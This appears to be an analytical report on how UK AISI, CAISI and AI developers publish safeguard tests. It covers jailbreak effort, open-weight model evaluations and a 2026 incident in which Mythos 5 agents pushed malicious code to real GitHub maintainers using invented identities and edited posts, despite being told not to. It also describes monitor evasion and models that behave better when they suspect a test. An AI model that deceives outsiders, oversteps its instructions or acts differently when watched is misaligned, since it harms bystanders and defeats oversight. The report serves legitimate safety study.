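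- **Working without written reasoning.** On competition mathematics, UK AISI put Astra's time horizon at 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 for Sol. This is a measure of how long a problem the model can solve half the time, here without writing anything out first. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.
- **Missing summaries.** Customers see a summary of the model's reasoning, and on long simulated cyber tasks up to 80 per cent of the summaries never arrived. A customer who relied on them to supervise an agent would have had little to read.

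The institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, ran out of time for tests on longer tasks, and made no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall. OpenAI's own tests showed that Astra could sometimes hide sabotage from a monitor that read only its reasoning, but a sensitive monitor that also saw its actions caught nearly everything. OpenAI acknowledged at the top of the card that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which suggests that the card is not purely advertising.

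OpenAI relied on its own staff and four private organisations to test for jailbreaks. The four organisations could see what each stage of the safeguards had blocked, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Those criteria are fairly demanding, because an attack had to unlock behaviour that the policy forbids, and OpenAI then rated it by how much hacking ability the model kept. OpenAI's automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company reported adding protections against them.

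Neither institute appears in that part of the card. The White House's request that OpenAI hold new models back from UK AISI became public three weeks later, but UK AISI clearly had Astra before the launch, so the request can't fully explain its absence. The institute may have spent its limited time on the model's conduct. OpenAI's heading for this part refers specifically to private organisations, so government testers may also have attacked the safeguards without OpenAI reporting it.

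Without a government result, readers have mainly OpenAI's figures. Astra refused 98.2 per cent of a fixed set of jailbreaks for the most severe biological requests, and Sol refused 10.3 per cent. OpenAI had generated those prompts to defeat earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. UK AISI had the same difficulty in 2024, when it tested the new Claude Sonnet with an attack built for the old one. The nonprofit SecureBio ran its own test and measured a smaller improvement. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the biological requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol, and allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones, down from 99 per cent for Sol.

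### The cards side by side

| Product and date | Institute | Access | Result in the card | Safeguard change linked to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | UK AISI | Prototypes, policy text, monitor's reasoning | Seven universal attacks in four rounds | All seven patched |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Prototypes | None | None |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | None named | Early version, for unnamed evaluators | None | None |
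| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | Model and its raw reasoning, in simulations | Supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs, then 2 of 500 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | Model, raw reasoning and customer interface | Better control of reasoning; missing summaries | None |

OpenAI's reporting of British work grew between the two cards. The passage on government testing in the ChatGPT Agent card is under 200 words long, while the two UK AISI sections in the Astra card total about 900 words, with far more figures and a statement of limitations after each set of tests. But only the earlier passage covers breaking safeguards, and only it describes a repair that followed a government finding. Outsiders therefore learn less about jailbreaks from the government tests reported in the Astra card, despite its greater length and detail.

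OpenAI paraphrased the institute in both system cards, and in 2025 it called the testers' investigations "thorough and instructive". UK AISI seems to have supplied much of the wording in the Astra sections, since a company would be unlikely to volunteer that the institute "makes no claims" about the model's overall monitorability. But neither card includes a signed statement from the institute, so readers can't be sure which parts are the institute's judgement and which are OpenAI's summary.

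Anthropic has recently released the same model in two forms. Its June 2026 card covers both Fable 5, whose extra safeguards block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A government test of Mythos measures capability, but only a test of Fable can measure the safeguards, so a statement that an institute tested "the model" would be nearly useless. Anthropic declined to allow a British pre-release test of Mythos 5.1, so there was none to report (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

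Limited government evidence is much less worrying for a mid-range model than for a flagship. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, opens with the judgement that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier. An institute with a few weeks and a small staff would sensibly spend them on Fable instead.

### The developer as editor

The developer decides which government findings go into a card, how much detail they get and whether they appear next to its own, usually more flattering, numbers. It can also change the text later. OpenAI revised the alignment chapter of the Astra card six days after publication, adding a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and removed a comparison chart from another part. Anthropic corrected its June card, which had described a grading change that the company had not yet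 made when it ran the tests. Both companies listed these changes openly, and the corrections made the cards more accurate.

The Astra system card reports supply-chain attacks in 12 per cent of runs. At the end of September, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported a rate more than twice as high. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, perhaps from the follow-up experiments that UK AISI had under way. OpenAI's change log up to that date lists no revision of the institute's figures, so someone who read only the card would have seen only the lower rate.

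Repairs made before release also hide how strong the attacks were. "Seven attacks, all patched" could refer to exploits that each took a month to develop, or to ones a student could have found over a weekend. The difference suggests how soon after launch somebody will find an eighth. The seven attacks also worked on prototypes that no customer used in that form, and the only information about the released product is that they were patched.

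A bare mention of testing is weaker still, and readers tend to pass over it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards section by section, began his review of the November release, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by explaining that he skips material that has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks the way anyone would expect. A line saying that a government institute had access is a good example. It may be true, and it protects the company if somebody later asks whether outsiders were involved, but it contains no finding.

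Outsiders can check how well a system card is written. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency and verifiability of Anthropic's June card with those of four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. The analysis comes from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at the research organisation Simula, which has no connection with CAISI. It was not intended to evaluate the models themselves. Finding out whether the safeguards work takes the kind of access that UK AISI had.

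The institutes' own publications don't fill this gap for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November. UK AISI published a cyber report two weeks later, but it covers the model only with its cyber safeguards off.

### Why developers leave out the attacks

Developers have a serious argument for withholding details, since publishing a weakness helps people exploit it. OpenAI kept the details of its prompt-injection testing out of the ChatGPT Agent card "to avoid providing a roadmap for future attackers", and it called the safeguards chapter a public summary of a fuller internal report. The argument is strongest for unfixed weaknesses, but it also applies to some extent to patched ones, because attackers can vary an old jailbreak until it works again. OpenAI does this when it tests its own models.

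That is a good reason to withhold the wording of an attack, and perhaps the technique, but a much weaker reason to withhold how many attacks each round produced, how many hours they took, or whether the testers confirmed the fixes. OpenAI's published total of seven gave terrorists nothing useful, and a count for each round wouldn't have either. Withholding the hours is slightly easier to justify, since a very low figure might encourage people to try.

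Companies may also be wary of such numbers because they can make a more open developer look worse. UK AISI's total of seven partly reflects how much OpenAI let it see. A competitor that gave testers a finished product for three days might truthfully report none. If customers or journalists ranked the two companies on those figures, the more open one might share less with testers next time. Publishing details of the access alongside the count, as OpenAI did in 2025, helps prevent that.

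## Trend reports and other results the institutes published on their own

UK AISI has mostly left companies unnamed in its own publications about safeguards so that nobody can rank them. It began doing this before the British government had published an agreement with any developer.

### Five models with colour names

On 20 May 2024, UK AISI published test results for five publicly available language models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. To test the models' safeguards, staff asked them harmful questions from HarmBench and a private set, first directly and then using one basic attack written for each model. The attacks either wrapped the question in a fixed template or used a few automated steps to write a new prompt for each question. As an example of a simple attack, the institute described telling a model to begin its reply with words like "Sure, I'm happy to help".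 Staff tuned each attack on a small batch of questions and scored it on different ones.

Most models refused most direct requests, although Green complied with up to 28 per cent of the private questions. Under attack, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five tries. The attacks barely changed the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so the harmful answers were probably about as accurate as the models could make them.

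UK AISI concluded that all the models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it gave safeguard results for only four of the five and did not explain why it left out the fifth, Yellow. Readers couldn't tell which companies had made the models or, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), whether the institute had tested the latest versions. The institute sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model. All five were already in public use, so anyone could have run similar attacks and named the models. Six months later, the institute named a model in the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

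### Expert hours in the Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, covers tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as an overview meant to counter hype. Most of the report is about capability, but a short chapter on safeguards contains the most informative British figures on how hard they are to bypass.

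UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that makes a model comply with most of the harmful requests it was trained to refuse. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Because every system could be broken, the institute compared them by how long a specialist needed to find such an attack.

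Its main example compares two leading systems, "Model A" and "Model B", released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Both tests used requests about biological misuse. The specialist needed 10 minutes with Model A, using a weakness that was already public, and the attack worked 98 per cent of the time. Model B took more than seven hours and a newly invented attack, which worked 89 per cent of the time. UK AISI also published three comparisons that don't involve time between releases:

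| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Models A and B, released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | Ten times as long or more |
| One model, two kinds of harmful request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

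UK AISI described the change between Models A and B as a 40-fold increase in effort. The shorter time is so small that a few more minutes would greatly change this ratio. If the specialist had taken 20 minutes to look up the public weakness, the same seven hours would have been a 21-fold increase. It also gave a single time for each model, without a range, although luck must play some part in finding a jailbreak.

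The two times also measure different tasks. The ten minutes went to finding and applying an attack somebody else had already invented, while the seven hours went to inventing one. If the inventor of the Model B attack posted it online and the company didn't patch it, the next person would need only minutes. So the time an ordinary criminal needs depends heavily on which attacks are circulating and how quickly companies patch them, as well as on the filters themselves.

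The comparison of Models A and B is weak evidence for a trend because UK AISI did not disclose whether the same company made both. Two recent models from different companies differed by a factor of ten or more on biological requests. If a careless company made Model A and a careful one made Model B, much of the 40-fold increase could reflect that difference, with little improvement at either company. The institute did report progress at "certain AI systems", which it credited to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to faster repair of universal jailbreaks.

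In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government conceded that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies, but it still wrote that "huge strides are being made". The time a specialist needed to get past safeguards had risen from ten minutes to seven hours, or about one working day. That is a big improvement, but a small obstacle for a group prepared to spend months on a weapon. UK AISI reasonably expected a novice to need far longer, though a novice can also wait for a specialist to publish a method.

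The times may understate or overstate how long a real attacker would need. Testers sometimes have inside help, as UK AISI did at OpenAI, and an outsider would have worked more slowly. The institute also acknowledged that some models it tested had different safeguards from the public versions, but it didn't say which models. The seven hours could therefore apply to a configuration that no customer ever used. The institute warned that compliance is a poor measure of risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

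### Why protection varied

UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. It attributed most of the difference between systems to how much effort companies had put into building and testing defences, and to which products they chose to give the best ones. Biological misuse was the best-defended subject, partly because a company can build a monitor for one subject without covering the others. The biological material a filter must block also has fewer innocent uses, so blocking it annoys fewer customers. Coverage had gaps even within a single subject, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

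More capable models were not much harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with their average resistance in a public attack competition that it had worked on with Gray Swan AI. The R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Greater capability can even help an attacker. If a model understands an obscure language or code that its smaller monitor doesn't, the attacker and the model can discuss a forbidden subject unnoticed.

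The missing names therefore matter to readers. Public benchmark scores measure capability, but resistance to attack depends mostly on how hard a company has tried, so a buyer needs to know whose safeguards took 30 minutes to break and whose took ten times as long. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can't find this out. Neither can a minister deciding whether voluntary commitments are working, unless officials pass on the names privately. Anonymity also spreads suspicion unfairly, because a company with good defences can't prove that its safeguards weren't the ones broken in 30 minutes.

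UK AISI said it did not label individual models or developers because it wanted to illustrate broad trends, not to benchmark them. But it also described safeguard progress as rapid or very muted depending on the system, which is a good argument against reporting only the trend.

### No second edition so far

UK AISI planned regular editions of its trends report. Its list of posts up to late October 2026 doesn't include a second edition, though the first is less than a year old. The institute has updated one trend, on hacking. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

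The expert times for breaking safeguards have had no comparable update, although they are probably just as outdated. UK AISI has also had an automated jailbreak method since February 2026, and hours of human effort are a much less useful measure when software does the searching. In June, Anthropic reported that nobody, including UK AISI, had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its launch. If that is right, the institute's record of breaking every system had ended, at least for one product in the time available. That would be a more important result than anything in the 2025 chapter on safeguards, but Anthropic is the only public source for it.

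### Mythos Preview and other models named in 2026

In 2026 UK AISI often named American models, usually when reporting what they could do. It published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement of the model on 7 April. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network that the two institutes later used to test Kimi K3. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

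The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected businesses. It also noted that Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial equipment, but that the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the machinery. A newer version of Mythos later cleared all of the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

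UK AISI published nothing about safeguards in this evaluation. Staff explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network, so they measured what it could do for someone who already had network access and could get it to attack. Anthropic released the model only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. The main safeguard was therefore Anthropic's choice of customers, which a jailbreak test can't assess.

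Outsiders could at least check the capability claims against other evidence. Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, since GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of benchmarks and had been released without catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. There is very little independent evidence for a similar review of a leading model's safeguards.

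The clearest British exception in 2026 is GPT-5.5. UK AISI evaluated its hacking ability around the start of May, and press coverage of the results mentioned the universal jailbreak for its cyber safeguards. So the institute sometimes lets bad news about the safeguards on a named American model become public. Its other safeguard work that year mostly concerned methods or smaller systems. In July it described early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies run internally. In October it reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and did little other damage, but further training by a user might undo it.

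### Chinese models, tested without an agreement

CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model, because its staff can download the weights and run them on their own servers. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of the leading Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using 19 benchmarks to compare them with four American models: Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss.

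When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow instructions that an attacker had planted. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

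Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a response from Congress saying the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models.

The gap between 94 and 8 per cent is too large to dismiss, but it was measured with only one familiar technique. The American models probably did better because their makers had trained them against common attacks and DeepSeek mostly hadn't. They can't have been nearly unbreakable, because UK AISI reported less than three months later that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights instead of using the company's own service, so any filters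 on DeepSeek's servers played no part. That is the right comparison for a business that wants to run the model itself, but it is a less fair test of how DeepSeek protects its own app.

CAISI tested safeguards much more thoroughly in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which it finished on 8 July and released nine days later. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious cyber requests. It tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the one that worked best on each model, which is a harder test than trying a single technique. It then checked how much useful detail each answer contained.

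GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit over as many as 300 messages, it never refused. Its cyber safeguards therefore seem to depend on whether a request sounds malicious, and a careful attacker can easily avoid that. The model also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, and in more detail.

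GLM-5.2 did worse in a separate test by the nonprofit SaferAI. It refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The two tests' results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit exercises, had no stated criminal purpose.

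CAISI also ran the safeguard tests on Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and on GPT-5.5, in the configuration the public gets, with the companies' classifiers switched on. So a report about a Chinese model also contains a recent government safeguard test of named products from two companies with testing agreements. CAISI charted the results but wrote almost nothing about how the American models differed from each other. The appendix lists capability scores to a decimal place for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but has no such table for safeguards.

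CAISI's other evaluations of Chinese models contained much less about safeguards, as did its joint work with UK AISI on Kimi K3:

| Published | Model and developer | What the testers reported about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, DeepSeek | Jailbreak and hijacking rates, compared with American models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | Nothing |
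| May 2026 | V4 Pro, DeepSeek | Nothing |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | Refusals, jailbreaks, level of detail and hijacking, compared with American models |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | One finding, that safeguards did not prevent offensive cyber work |

When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, it measured how often the model repeated Chinese Communist Party positions in four languages and how many people had downloaded it, but it did not test whether anyone could jailbreak it. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models.

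UK AISI and CAISI published a quick assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests, but they still named the model and reported that its safeguards were weak. Open models matter to UK AISI because it argues that strong safeguards on the best closed systems give defenders an "adaptation buffer", time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available. In July 2026 it estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, so the buffer is getting shorter.

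### Does the absence of an agreement explain the openness?

The institutes have reason to be franker about companies whose cooperation they don't need. UK AISI depends on developers for unreleased models, helpful-only versions and information about how filters work. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised the voluntary system in May 2024 for giving UK AISI access only when companies agree. A company that looks bad in a published comparison could cooperate less next time, but DeepSeek has no such cooperation to withdraw.

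The published results only partly fit this explanation. Two of the five Chinese evaluations contain no safeguard test, so testers without an agreement don't always examine safeguards or report on them. Governments have also published unflattering findings about American companies that were cooperating with them, including the high jailbreak rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

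The Action Plan directs CAISI to publish on Chinese models and to assess foreign influence and the state of international competition, which is probably why CAISI counted downloads and party slogans. Results that show American models ahead also suit the administration, as Lutnick's statement showed. CAISI has not yet published a test in which an American company's safeguards did worse than a Chinese competitor's, and how it handled such a result would reveal a lot about its independence.

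Security is a more respectable reason for the institutes to treat open and closed models differently. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak for Claude, so it makes sense to tell the company privately and wait. Z.ai can't patch copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded, so a warning that its safeguards are weak does the public almost no harm and helps businesses that are thinking of using it. This argument justifies secrecy about methods and unpatched flaws in closed models, but not about which company needed 30 minutes and which needed ten times as long, especially after the flaws are fixed.

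Testing closed products also takes more resources. CAISI tried public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 and had a language model grade the answers, which takes little besides computing power. Breaking a well-defended American system takes a specialist at least several hours, and the specialist may be relying on confidential company documents, which would make the results harder to publish even if nobody at the institute wanted to spare the company embarrassment.

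The GLM-5.2 assessment shows that some safeguard testing of American products doesn't require special access, because CAISI reached Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through cloud services. CAISI could run the same 30 public jailbreaks against each new American release and publish each product's score by name. This would miss the subtler flaws that UK AISI found with OpenAI's help, but it would show buyers which products are still vulnerable to attacks that anyone can copy from the internet.

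## Incident reports from government cyber tests in 2026

Over four days in late July 2026, AI agents being tested in a UK AISI hacking evaluation took actions on the live internet against people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. The evaluation was not designed to study how models treat outsiders, but the accident led UK AISI and two developers to publish accounts of the same events, which rarely happens after a planned test. AISI's *Incident Report* and a post by OpenAI (2026) both came out on 4 August. UK AISI and Anthropic followed with longer analyses on 23 October.

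### What the agents did

The exercise used two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into to find a hidden piece of data. UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as is usual in such capability tests, and had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

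In 10 runs, an agent acted outside the exercise. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol, and most were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. That agent decided that a stranger's open-source project would get it into the simulated network, and it proposed a malicious change to the project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It then invented people to vouch for the change and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, but it conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

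UK AISI's general security monitoring detected the incident on 28 July, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, but nobody had been monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider. It had reason to reconsider after 21 July, when it published a post reporting that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. After the incident, it began searching old tests for behaviour it had missed, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

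Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praised UK AISI's 35-page technical report, published within a week of the alarm, as "admirably thorough". The headline is harsher than the institute's description. UK AISI stressed that no model had escaped from its test environment, since staff had allowed the internet connection the agents used.

### The accounts side by side

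Anthropic reports its findings in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Bot Mutiny summarises in detail in *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The three parties agree on most of the facts and disagree more about how to judge them.

| Point | UK AISI | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Anthropic: 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs. OpenAI: two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol |
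| Instructions about the internet | Did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone | OpenAI: agents had no explicit rules on using the internet |
| Mistakes in the task | Contributed, but don't fully explain the behaviour | Anthropic: made success by permitted means very difficult, if not impossible |
| Who caught the malicious code | A maintainer refused it; a member of the public tested suspicious code safely | Anthropic: an outside developer tested other code from the agent and warned the maintainers |
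| Verdict on the conduct | "Potentially deceptive" | Anthropic: "a severe form of dishonesty" |
| Would the usual safeguards have caught it? | Not tested | Anthropic: those on Fable 5 would have flagged it immediately |

Anthropic's nine runs and the one involving GPT-5.6 Sol add up to the total of ten. UK AISI had reported that one agent left accounts and other material in public for later agents to use. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's first unsanctioned action was to reuse a login credential that another company's agent had left exposed in an unsanctioned action of its own. Its second was a failed attempt to make a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet.

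OpenAI learned of this on 3 August, the day before both organisations published. It said UK AISI considered the two actions unsanctioned because they involved real outside services and the task did not require them. OpenAI didn't say whether it agreed, and blamed the incident on test configurations and controls combined with more capable models.

Anthropic judged its own model more severely than UK AISI had in August. It had never seen any of its models aim this kind of social engineering at real people, either in an earlier incident or in an internal evaluation. However, the instructions had mistakenly put the intended route into the network off limits, and Mythos 5 tried permitted methods before it turned to GitHub. Anthropic therefore considered the overreach somewhat less severe than in one of the four separate cases it described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*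 (2026), none of which arose in UK government tests.

The mistake in the instructions does not fully excuse the model's behaviour. UK AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in some runs with correct instructions. It also found that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with the faulty instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). That route was the intended one, but the model had been explicitly told not to use it.

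### Did the model know the people were real?

In August it was "uncertain" to what extent the model had recognised real targets, according to a UK AISI technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Both organisations then reran the episode many times in simulations without internet access, varying what the model knew.

Anthropic restarted the original run from different points. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points, but in 13 per cent when Anthropic added a remark about possible harm to real people to the model's prior reasoning. Once the attack was under way, warnings made almost no difference. Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2 per cent of those replays, and in 5 per cent when the transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggested that the model had built up a kind of "momentum".

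An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, UK AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rewrote this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in all 25 samples. About four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

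Anthropic's 13 per cent and UK AISI's 100 per cent are not directly comparable because the two teams intervened at different moments. Järviniemi and colleagues changed the summary just before the model submitted its malicious code, after it had chosen a target and made a plan. Their result is better compared with Anthropic's later replays, in which 95 per cent of attacks continued despite the evidence. Both teams found that Mythos 5 mostly ignored evidence of harm once it had settled on a plan. Only Anthropic tested the earlier stage, where such evidence changed the model's behaviour. An outright prohibition worked much better than any amount of evidence, though it still failed about one time in eight.

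The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake were often bad. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to Anthropic's training data to confirm it.

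Much of the published evidence on refusals comes from asking a model for something harmful and grading the reply. This kind of test would have made Mythos 5 look much safer than it was, because the model usually gave the right answer when someone asked about the attack and then carried it out.

### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic and UK AISI both found that Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often. In Anthropic's replays, the newer models, including Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and an internal research model, each started the attack at most 13 per cent of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios in a simulated test. UK AISI had also used this test on GPT-6 Astra before its release, as described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

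| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
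| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum. UK AISI declined to draw that conclusion because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise had been for, it identified a test of alignment 45 per cent of the time. Newer Anthropic models did both far more often. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its score shows little about how it will treat a real stranger's project.

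This suspicion may have made the newer Claude models' low figures too low. Believing that the targets are fake can have the opposite effect, because a model may then attack more freely than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may be too high.

The reasons in the table give Anthropic's explanation some support. Mythos 5 mostly gave up because something blocked it, whereas its successors mostly reasoned that the attack was out of bounds, which is what better training should produce. But a model that suspected it was in an alignment test would probably give the same reason.

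The newer models generally did worse in UK AISI's replays of the original incident, which began with the attack already in progress. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they would say, if asked, that it would harm real people. GPT-5.5 did too, despite its perfect score in the table. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. After reading its transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues thought its suspicion of being tested might explain part of the difference.

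The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the test. UK AISI's 100 scenarios show a 200-fold drop between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Ticong reported that severely harmful actions in Anthropic's own simulations fell from roughly 80 per cent of runs to about 30 per cent. The two tests count different things, so their results needn't match, but a buyer who saw only one would view the newer model very differently from a buyer who saw only the other.

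Anthropic could do more than UK AISI to settle the question, because it knows how it trained the models and can examine their internal activity. It has measured how often awareness of being tested shapes a model's choices. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the figures from a November system card: 32 per cent of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35 for Mythos 5.1, 36 for Opus 5.5 and 43 for Mythos 5.2. But cheema found almost nothing in the card about whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Until Anthropic publishes such an estimate, UK AISI's caution is the safer reading. Both explanations could be partly right, since training a model to think harder about the limits of its task might also make it more suspicious of a test.

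Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that testers should take bad behaviour seriously even when the model claims to be in a simulation. Mythos 5 made that claim when the people involved were real. OpenAI also found that in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, where the work was real, its models reasoned that they were in a simulation.

### Containment, conduct and misuse

The incident exposed weaknesses in UK AISI's containment and in the restraint that Anthropic had trained into Mythos 5. It provides little evidence about whether a criminal could get past a developer's filters, because the filters were off and nobody was trying to misuse the model. The agents used harmful methods to carry out a legitimate task.

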